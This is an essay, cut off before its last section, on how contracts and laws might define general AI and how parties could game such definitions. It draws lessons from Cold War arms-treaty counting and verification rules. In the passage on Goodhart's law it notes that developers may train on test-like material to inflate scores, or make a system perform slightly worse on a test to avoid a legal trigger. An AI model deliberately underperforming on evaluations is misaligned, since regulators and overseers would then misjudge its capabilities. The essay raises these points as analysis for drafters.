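# How legal and contractual definitions of general AI can be written and gamed

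## What would a legal definition of general AI have to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 while looking for a book title (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). For years, few people outside a small research community used the term. Drafters of contracts, laws and proposed treaties now use it too, or related terms such as "frontier AI" and "superintelligence" (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across most intellectual tasks).

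Once a system counts as general AI under a law or contract, a payment may fall due, a licence may end, or a company may have to report to a regulator. The event or finding that changes the parties' rights in this way is called a trigger. AGI is an awkward trigger because there is no agreed test for it. The AGI Society, a research association, reviewed decades of proposed tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found none that researchers generally accept.

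### Legal, scientific and marketing uses of the word

Companies usually go to court over whether a system is general AI when they stand to gain from opposite answers, and by then each side has hired an expert. A legal definition therefore has to lead both sides, and a judge who is not a specialist, to the same answer from the same evidence.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations*, by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, draws on EU and US law to set out six requirements for a legal definition. It must not cover cases that need no regulation or leave out cases that do. It must be precise and understandable. People should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. It should keep working as the technology changes. Some of these requirements are constitutional. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is unconstitutional if people "of common intelligence must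 necessarily guess at its meaning".

Schuett checked existing definitions of "AI" against the list and found them flexible but vague and far too broad. He expected definitions of AGI to be no better, because he doubted that anyone could define generality without vagueness. He suggested naming narrower capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he described as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that wording covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

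Schuett gave two reasons not to rely on judges to resolve a vague definition, even though they handle vague words every day: vagueness comes in degrees, and leaving the definition to the courts changes only who has to solve the problem. Some common-law scholars would be content to leave it to the courts, which they trust to build up a meaning case by case. But that takes several cases, and a clause about the arrival of AGI may produce only one.

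Scientists can work with several definitions of AGI at once, and can even find them useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three prominent definitions and concludes that they describe "three quantities" rather than estimate the same one. The date of AGI's arrival therefore depends on which definition is used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

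Companies use the term even more loosely in marketing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Asked by one of them whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Such statements carry little legal risk when no contract clause depends on them, but if one had, the other party's lawyers would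 have quoted Brockman's welcome as an admission.

### Rules, standards and proxies

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on the level of detail, a point Kaplow repeated in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). "Profit above a stated sum" is crude and a set of ten tests with pass marks is elaborate, but both are rules if the numbers are in the text when it is signed.

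With a rule, the drafters pay to work out the content in advance. With a standard, everyone who needs to predict the eventual ruling pays for advice, and the court does the work again. A law that will apply to dozens of models can spread the cost of a careful rule over all of them. Drafters of a clause between two companies that can be triggered only once have no way to spread that cost, so they have a reason to settle for a standard, though they may later spend the savings on litigation.

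Most rules about qualities that are hard to observe rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality itself. A fairground operator who wants to know whether the safety bar will hold a child measures the child's height. A proxy can produce both false triggers and misses, as when a smoke alarm goes off because of burnt toast or stays silent while a sofa smoulders. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces missed fires but increases false alarms. A drafter who moves a numerical threshold for AI makes the same trade-off, which Schuett's first two requirements express in legal terms.

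Companies respond to thresholds. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people have a reason to aim at it. If schools are ranked by exam pass rates, some will drill pupils on old papers and keep weak pupils out of the exam, which raises pass rates without anyone learning more. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues warn in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test, and they advise examiners to rephrase the questions. With a legal trigger, some parties will instead want a low score. A developer that loses money or takes on duties when its system counts as general has a reason to make the system do slightly worse on the test.

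### What a drafter can choose from

The oldest approach is to describe tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This comes close to what people care about, and it adapts as technology changes. But it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. "Most" could refer to job titles, hours worked or wages paid, and each sets a different threshold. A judge would also have to decide what counts as "economically valuable", which Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued in Information Age is a value judgement, since it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

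A contract can define general AI by a test score, which is either above a threshold or below it. But a score measures performance on particular questions under particular conditions, so if the contract omits those conditions, the threshold only appears precise, as the case of Astra below shows. Tests also become outdated. Once the best systems answer every question correctly, a harder version replaces the test, but the contract may still refer to the old one.

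A definition can be based on an input, which is easier to count than an ability. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of ability changes. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, so a threshold set between the two would have covered the older model and missed the newer one. That comparison depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably used more than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

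Economic results such as revenue or profit are an attractive test because auditors already check them. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered a profit figure of $100 billion as a mark of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea because the iPhone earns billions and is not generally intelligent. A profit test would also miss a general AI that a laboratory kept for internal research and never sold.

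A drafter can also list systems by name instead of describing them. This is the most certain wording on the day of signing, but it also goes out of date the fastest. A list from September 2026 that named GPT-6 Astra would have needed an amendment by mid-November, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) already listed a test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The parties could also dispute whether a new version number makes a new system.

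The remaining option is to name a body, such as a board, an agency or a panel of experts, and let it decide. This deals with vagueness by giving someone the last word, but how well it works depends on how the body is appointed. Aguilera Briones proposes that anyone who adopts a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who profits from a given verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise it. A panel that one party picks and pays will do badly on these questions, however good its members are.

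Schuett recommends combining these elements, because each added condition excludes cases that the others wrongly include. But each added condition also gives a party that wants to stay outside the definition another way to do so.

### Attempts to measure generality

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known early attempt at a definition. It reviews nine earlier definitions and classifies systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. Performance has six levels: no AI, emerging, competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than every human). Breadth is either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the chess computer Deep Blue's classification as virtuoso and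 narrow. The language models of 2023 were general but only emerging.

The scheme by Morris and colleagues cleared up much confusion, but it would make a poor contract term because it defines "general" as a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, without listing the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 to the split into just narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of breadth. More degrees allow a better description, but they also give the parties more boundaries to dispute.

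In October 2025, Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They took ten components from it, each worth ten points. An examiner tests the system on tasks for each component and adds up the points. A score of 100 means the system is AGI.

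| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

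A lawyer would reach for the total score, but it is the weakest part. Reynolds, in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however many points it collects for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averages let strengths hide weak components. As the table shows, GPT-5 would have triggered a clause set at 50 points, but not one requiring at least five points in every component, because it falls short in five of the ten. If the parties multiplied the components instead of adding them, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its whole score to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings are reasonable, and they recommend publishing the full profile with the total. But a contract needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose the formula that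 turns the profile into one, and that choice can decide the case.

The grading is also open to interpretation. The ten components are descriptions of tasks with examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at their own estimates. They deliberately avoided a fixed set of questions because it would be easier to train for. In court, two expert witnesses could give the same system different scores. The framework also provides no current scores, since the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain lists no model later than GPT-5.

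Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues, comes closer to a test that a tribunal could run. It also has ten parts, but not the same ten: it lists social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) separately, and doesn't list speed. Under the framework, the test questions should stay secret, and an independent third party should audit both the questions and the results. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who take the same tests under the same conditions. The results show where a system falls in the human range on each faculty. So far the protocol has no scores, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests hardly exist yet for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

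These frameworks compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a "well-educated adult", but in effect this means someone who has mastered every tested area, which few graduates have. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that because people vary, "human-level" cannot define anything, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) would stop using humans as the standard altogether. The first objection may well be right mathematically, but it matters less to a drafter, because a contract doesn't need the true human level, only a sample of people that both sides accept in advance. Burnell and colleagues describe how to recruit one.

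### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

Suppose three pairs of companies signed contracts in the summer of 2026, each with a payment due when AGI arrives. The first pair copied its definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter. The second defined AGI as "a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-3", and the third as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a figure that some AI laws use. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It has since released GPT-6.2, but there is enough public information about Astra to judge it against these definitions.

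Under the charter wording the payment is probably not due, but the parties could argue about it for years. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, another test in OpenAI's results, the figure is 41.4%, according to the AGI Society. Huxiu notes that Astra can work alone for about twelve hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only about seventy minutes if the rate must be 80%. Few employers would say that a system with these results outperforms people at most paid work. Yet the party seeking payment could call the analyst firm Forrester, which declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra meets the definition Forrester had published thirteen months earlier. That would be enough for an expert's report, even though Forrester's definition is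 different from the charter's and easier to meet.

The test-score contract makes a payment due at "a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-3" but does not specify the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task and keeps its notes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation designed it around its own idea of AGI, the ability to pick up any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's results for Astra with two different harnesses. The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning between steps. The payment is therefore due with the second harness but not with the first.

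There is no neutral way to fill that gap. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use, though they admit that intelligence then depends on the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that mask a missing memory. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that humans rely on notebooks and calculators too. If any harness counts, a weaker model may even meet the trigger: the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, report that their harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The second pair of companies could therefore owe each other money for the arrival of AGI even though ARC Prize, which created their test, does not claim that Astra is AGI and warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove it.

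Under the compute contract the payment is almost certainly due. OpenAI has published no total for Astra, but Brockman called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, as PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Assume, as a round number, that each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second. Together they would perform 10^20 a second and reach the contract's threshold of 10^26 in less than twelve days. But Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had already passed that threshold in February 2025, and projected about thirty such models by the start of 2027. If the parties meant the threshold to mark a singular event, it was a poor choice, because the industry was about to pass it every few weeks. The companies in this example would also have to prove that Astra had passed it. When developers disclose too little,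 Epoch AI has to estimate their training compute from outside. OpenAI has the logs that would settle the figure, but the companies would see them only if OpenAI agreed or a court ordered it.

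## How did arms treaties turn capability into numbers?

The American and Soviet officials who negotiated nuclear arms cuts in the 1980s also had to limit quantities that only the other side knew. Each government feared the destruction the other could cause, which depended on how many warheads the other had ready to launch. A satellite cannot photograph a warhead inside a missile in a closed silo, but it can photograph silos, submarines and bombers. Negotiators therefore counted these objects and agreed how many warheads each would stand for. This kind of provision, called a counting rule, sets how an object counts toward a limit, regardless of what it actually carries or can do.

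The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a general description of what they were limiting. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, cut "strategic offensive arms" without defining the term. The Soviet Union had wanted to include American aircraft based in Europe and on carriers, and the United States refused. According to the US government's commentary, preserved as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the negotiators instead listed the types of missile and bomber they would limit, and worded the definitions to cover modernized replacements. If a completely new kind of weapon appeared, a joint commission would discuss whether it counted, but its owner could deploy it in the meantime.

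### Counting launchers and multiplying

START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with a total of 6,000 warheads. The treaty defines a "warhead" as "a unit of account" and uses "reentry vehicle" for the cone that protects a nuclear weapon as it falls back through the atmosphere. The number of warheads counted under the treaty often differed from the number of cones on missiles.

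The count began with launchers, meaning silos, submarine tubes and mobile launchers. Under Article III of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, every deployed launcher counted as containing a missile, even if it was empty. A new silo joined the count when builders finished pouring the concrete or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came earlier. A submarine's tubes joined when the submarine first entered the water. To take a silo off the count, the owner had to visibly destroy it, either by digging it out to a depth of eight metres or by blowing it up to a depth of six. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, describes 100 American silos that had stood empty since 2005 or 2008 but still counted as if they were armed, because the United States had not destroyed them.

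Each side then multiplied its count for each missile type by the number of warheads per missile that an agreed database listed for that type. The American Trident D-5 counted as eight warheads, so a submarine with 24 tubes for it counted as 192, however many warheads its missiles actually carried.

A side could get the number of warheads counted for a missile type lowered, but only within a quota. In 1987 the two governments had listed the Soviet SS-N-18 missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 the Soviet foreign minister assured his American counterpart in writing that these missiles now carried three, and that his country had destroyed the front ends built for seven. The parties changed the figure to three and counted the other four warheads per missile against the quota, which limited each side to 1,250 such reductions at a time.

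Missiles designed after 1991 had no entry in the database, so the negotiators relied on flight tests instead. A new type counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that any missile of that type had released in a test. The manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle counted as a release even if the missile released nothing. An obvious way to evade the rule was to test a missile with two reentry vehicles when it could carry six.

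The negotiators added a minimum warhead count, known informally as the 40 percent rule, so that a country could not lower a missile's count by testing it with fewer warheads than it could carry. The minimum is 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly the weight it can send toward a target), divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. The US commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and 440 divided by 100 is 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads even if its owner only ever tested it with one. In modern designs about half the throw-weight goes to reentry vehicles, but the Soviet side insisted on 40% because some of its missiles were less efficient.

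AI developers can have the same reason to hold back in a test. The 40 percent rule worked on missiles because physics ties the number of warheads, which an owner might conceal, to the weight the missile can lift, which is harder to conceal. Drafters of AI clauses would need a similar link.

The counting rules produced precise totals that were far from the real ones. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) compares the official figures for July 2009 with the forces actually deployed. The United States was counted as having more than 5,900 warheads but deployed about 2,200. Russia was counted as having almost 3,900, while most analysts put the real figure at 2,600 to 2,700. Neither country had cheated; the United States had removed more warheads from its missiles than the rules credited.

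For bombers, the error went the other way, and the treaty counted fewer weapons than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and each additional bomber counted as the number of warheads it was equipped to carry. The discounts left up to 1,500 American weapons (150 × 10) and 1,440 Soviet ones (180 × 8) uncounted, so the two countries' undercounts were nearly equal. Bombers that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead each, though they could hold 16 or more weapons.

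The discount was deliberate. As Pifer explains, American negotiators had argued for about forty years that bombers were the least dangerous part of a nuclear force, because they are slow, can be recalled and must get past air defences. On that view, a bomb on an aircraft should count for less than a warhead on a missile because it is less useful in a surprise attack.

### One bomber, one warhead

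The next treaty, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no counting rules. The United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and each decided for itself which warheads to count. The United States included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia left out all bomber weapons. They never had to reconcile their methods, because the limit applied only on 31 December 2012 and a new treaty replaced this one before then.

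That new treaty was New START, which the two countries signed in April 2010. NTI's copy of the text, *New START Treaty*, gives three limits: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. For missiles, the negotiators dropped attribution and counted the reentry vehicles actually on board. The US Navy loads different numbers on different Tridents, so a single figure for the type would have overstated its force. Counting actual loads meant that inspectors had to look inside missiles. A conventional warhead on one of these missiles counts as nuclear because telling the two apart would have required even more intrusive inspections.

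For bombers the negotiators kept attribution and set the number at one. The table shows what that did to a single aircraft.

| Treaty | Count for a B-52H bomber equipped for 20 cruise missiles |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 10, or 20 if it was beyond the first 150 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002), American method | the weapons loaded on it or stored for it at its base |
| Moscow Treaty (2002), Russian method | 0 |
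| New START (2010) | 1 |

Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, calculated the effect of New START's bomber-counting rule in March 2010, before the treaty was signed. A base with 22 nuclear-armed B-52s would count as 22 weapons even if its bunkers held hundreds. Under the rule, about 2,100 American warheads counted as 1,650, and about 2,600 Russian ones as 1,740. This left out about 1,310 warheads, more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had between them. Kristensen called it a "fake" counting rule. He supported the treaty, but pointed out that both countries could use the room this left under the limit to put more warheads on missiles, and could end up with more deployed weapons than the Moscow Treaty had allowed.

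*An Independent Assessment of New START*, a critique published by the Heritage Foundation in 2010, notes that the new treaty dropped START I's cap on the number of cruise missiles per bomber and its ban on putting intercontinental missiles on aircraft. It argues that a plane carrying several intercontinental missiles, each with several warheads, would still count as one warhead. This was a remote possibility, although the United States had tested launching such a missile from an aircraft decades earlier. The criticism of the drafting is still sound. Bombers got their discount because they are slow and can be recalled, but the rule attaches the discount to the aircraft, so it would apply even when the bomber carries missiles that are fast and can't be recalled once fired.

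Defenders of the rule replied that neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so an inspector who looked inside a bomber would find none. On that basis, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argued that counting one weapon per bomber could even be an overcount. Kristensen reports that American officials wanted to count the weapons in the bunkers instead, but that Russia refused to let inspectors in. The Center suggested that Russia may not have wanted inspectors at its bomber bases at all, or may have wanted to keep treating stored weapons as not deployed.

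The refusal explains why the negotiators had to pick an arbitrary number, but not why they settled on one warhead per bomber. Kristensen asked why they had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, a middling load for the two countries' bombers. Neither figure would have required more inspection than one did. But at ten each, the 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would have counted as 360 warheads against Russia's limit of 1,550, instead of 36, and Russia would have had to cut other weapons. Both governments had resisted large changes to their forces during the talks, so they most likely chose one because it let them keep what they had.

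It isn't clear who gained from the rule. The Center thought any advantage lay with the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers, but by Kristensen's estimate, the rule left out almost twice as many Russian weapons as American ones.

### Measuring aircraft and missiles

To count heavy bombers, the parties to START I first had to define them. The treaty names the existing types and sets a test for future ones. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* (Federation of American Scientists), which contains the US government's commentary, explains the test. A bomber is heavy if it can fly more than 8,000 kilometres or is equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. If one aircraft of a type meets either condition, every aircraft of that type counts as a heavy bomber.

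The drafters carefully defined "range", since an aircraft's range depends on its load and how the pilot flies it. The aircraft must carry 7,500 kilograms of weapons, start with full tanks, fly as fuel-efficiently as possible and not refuel on the way. It must land with no more than 5% of its fuel left. But only the owner could run that test, so the other side would have had to take its word for the result.

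The negotiators added a measurement that anyone with an overhead photograph could try to estimate. An aircraft with an "integrated planform area" greater than 310 square metres counts as a heavy bomber unless its owner satisfies the other side that it has neither the range nor the missiles to qualify as one. This is the area of the whole aircraft seen from directly above, including the fuselage and tail. The negotiators chose 310 to cover new aircraft about as big as the Soviet Backfire bomber, whose status they left to a separate political declaration. However, the treaty does not define "integrated planform area", and the parties relied on a shared understanding of it.

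Size is a crude proxy for range, and used alone it would wrongly count large aircraft that cannot fly far. In START I, size only creates a presumption that the aircraft counts, which the owner can rebut with its flight data. If the owner keeps the data secret, the aircraft counts. This works well when one party knows more than the other, but only if both have signed the agreement. It would not have helped the two companies with the compute contract, because OpenAI had not signed that contract.

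START I also defined when a new version of a missile counted as a new type. This mattered because a country could not add warheads to an existing type beyond its number in the database, so it needed a new type to carry more. The missile had to differ from every earlier type in at least one listed respect, not just in name. Qualifying differences included a different number of stages, a different kind of propellant, a change of at least 10% in length or launch weight, and a change of at least 5% in first-stage diameter. An increase in throw-weight counted only if it was at least 21% and the first-stage length also changed by at least 5%. The drafters wanted a new type to require real engineering work and flight tests.

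### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with something vaguer than warheads, the ability of a defensive system to shoot down long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other could strike first and survive the retaliation if it could defend its whole territory. They therefore limited ABM systems to two small sites each, and later to one.

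Defences against aircraft and short-range missiles remained legal, but a good enough air defence missile might also hit a long-range missile. The parties promised not to give these systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or test them "in an ABM mode", but they did not define "strategic ballistic missile" or "tested in an ABM mode". The Congressional Research Service's April 2000 briefing, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, describes what followed.

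The United States issued its own interpretation when it signed. It would regard an interceptor as tested in an ABM mode in any of these cases:

- its target flew like a strategic missile
- the test took place together with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range
- the interceptor climbed to a height that made no sense for shooting down aircraft

In 1978 the two sides agreed on a joint definition, which they kept secret. The Pentagon also had a rule of thumb, the "Foster Box", named after an official who described it to the Senate in 1972. If a target flew faster than 2 kilometres a second or the interception took place above 40 kilometres, government reviewers examined the test more closely, but exceeding either threshold did not settle whether the test broke the treaty.

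In the treaty's first fifteen years, the United States repeatedly questioned Soviet compliance. Most of the disputes fell into grey areas, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), and the two governments settled them by writing agreed statements like the one on testing. The vague standard slowly became a set of rules, but this took repeated disputes and a standing commission to discuss them.

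Changes in missile technology then made the other undefined term, "strategic", harder to apply. In 1972 both sides took "strategic" missiles to mean those limited by a parallel agreement, which included an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s that missile was no longer in service, but China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. If the threshold was still 1,400 kilometres, the treaty restricted any defence against regional missiles like China's. The United States badly wanted such defences after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

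The United States proposed drawing the line at the speed of the target. A ballistic missile has to go faster to fly farther, so the speed of a test target shows what class of missile the defence is practising against. The Chinese missile reached about 5 kilometres a second, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. The proposal would have restricted only interceptors that had demonstrated, presumably in tests, that they could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second.

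Russia answered that an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles without having been tested against one. It wanted the line drawn at a target speed of 3 kilometres a second, and a limit on interceptor speed as well. A faster interceptor can reach more distant targets and so protect a larger area, regardless of what it has been tested against. The United States could accept an interceptor limit of 3 kilometres a second for its army's most advanced system, which reportedly flew at about 2.8. But it refused to apply that limit to all systems, because two designs under consideration for the navy flew at between 4 and 4.8. Each government wanted a definition that allowed its own programmes.

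In September 1997 the parties to the 1972 treaty reached a compromise. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a defence is permitted if, in its tests, the interceptor never exceeds 3 kilometres a second, the target never exceeds 5 kilometres a second, and the target's range is no more than 3,500 kilometres. The hardest question was how to treat faster interceptors, which the Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers. It sets the same limits on targets and bans basing these interceptors in space, but meeting these conditions does not make a system legal. The parties did not define which faster systems were permitted, so each government still had to judge for itself whether its own complied with the treaty.

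Much of the wording in these short texts closes loopholes. They define speed as speed relative to the Earth. A missile tested even once against a ballistic target counts as an interceptor in all its launches. Space-based interceptors count as faster than 3 kilometres a second whatever their actual speed, which keeps them out of the safe category.

The 1997 agreements never entered into force. They could do so only together with a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. By April 2000 President Clinton had not sent the package to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the treaty itself, and the United States withdrew from it under his successor, George W. Bush. The three numbers were therefore never tested in a real dispute. Some members of Congress had expected them to do harm even without a dispute, because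 the United States might hold back its own faster systems to avoid long arguments with Russia over compliance.

### Why inaccurate counts can last

START I stayed in force for its full fifteen years even though its warhead count was off by thousands. The United States and Russia met New START's limits on time in 2018 and extended the treaty once before it expired in February 2026. The ABM Treaty's phrase "tested in an ABM mode" was much closer to what its drafters worried about, but it led to years of argument.

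An inaccurate counting rule can last if both sides get the same number from it. Americans and Russians could each work out the other's START I total from launchers they could see and a table they had both signed. They knew about the errors and allowed for them when they set the limits. A ceiling of 6,000 under one set of rules can't be directly compared with a ceiling of 1,550 under another, which is why Kristensen objected when the White House presented the difference as a 74% cut. START I's bomber discounts also left out about the same number of weapons on each side, which helped the rules last. A rule that left out 1,500 American weapons and no Soviet ones would have been just as accurate overall as one that left out 750 of each, but the Soviet Union would hardly have signed it.

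The errors also grew slowly. To exploit the bomber rule on a large scale, a country had to build bombers, which takes years and is hard to hide. And a missile's throw-weight meant much the same in 2009 as in 1991. Training compute is a less stable proxy for capability. The case of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that a compute threshold can become misleading within a year or two, even if everyone reports honestly.

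A workable definition does not protect an agreement from a party that no longer wants it. The Clinton administration maintained that the 1997 numbers would not delay any American missile defence programme. Its opponents in Congress wanted to defend the whole country, which the ABM Treaty prohibited however the parties distinguished one kind of interceptor from another.

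## How did treaty parties check each other's numbers?

For most of the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases. Each watched the other with satellites, radar and radio receivers, which the treaties call "national technical means". Negotiators could limit only what those instruments could pick up, so they based their definitions on how an object looked from above or what it did in a test. Counting the warheads themselves made sense only once inspectors could go inside.

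### Visible differences

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) set a separate limit on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Because a closed silo hides its missile, once a country had tested one launcher with such a missile, nearly every launcher of that type counted toward the limit. So did all the silos in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, whatever missiles they held.

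Aircraft were harder to check, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker. The treaty lists the Myasishchev as a heavy bomber, but the Soviet Union used 31 of them to refuel other aircraft. It promised to give these tankers "functionally related observable differences" within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty defines these as visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job, and the other side had to be able to verify them by national technical means.

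A difference therefore had to be visible from outside and affect what the aircraft could do. A red stripe along the fuselage would fail because the aircraft could still drop bombs. Removing the bomb-release wiring would stop the aircraft from dropping bombs, at least for a while, but satellites could not photograph the change. Replacing the bomb bay with a smooth, closed belly might meet both conditions.

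The negotiators accepted a weaker rule for existing heavy bombers. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from a B-52 with them, and the difference did not have to affect what it could carry. This distinction mattered less because both aircraft counted as heavy bombers anyway. The parties also agreed, without requiring any visible change, that the Soviet Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, was a different type from the Tupolev-95 bomber.

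The US Senate refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the six-month deadline for the tankers never began.

### Flight data, serial numbers and notices

Because START I counted new missiles by their flight tests, each side needed to know what happened in the other's tests. A missile under test radios back data about its operation, called telemetry. Under START I, the two countries agreed not to encrypt this data, so that each could record the other's. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains that New START did not need telemetry, because its inspectors counted warheads directly. The two countries still exchanged some telemetry to build confidence, usually for one launch a year.

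New START relied on a shared database that listed every missile, launcher and bomber with its type and location. Each missile and bomber carried a unique serial number that its owner applied and could never change. When a missile moved to another base, its owner had to notify the other side and update the entry. An inspector could therefore find a problem without counting the whole force, by reading a serial number that was listed at another base or missing from the database.

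Under START I, the United States had also stationed monitors permanently at the Votkinsk plant, where Russia builds its mobile missiles. The Congressional Research Service quotes an inspector who recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect. The George W. Bush administration agreed to end the arrangement, and Russia refused to restore it in New START. The new treaty instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, which gave the United States time to observe it by satellite.

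### One inspection from start to finish

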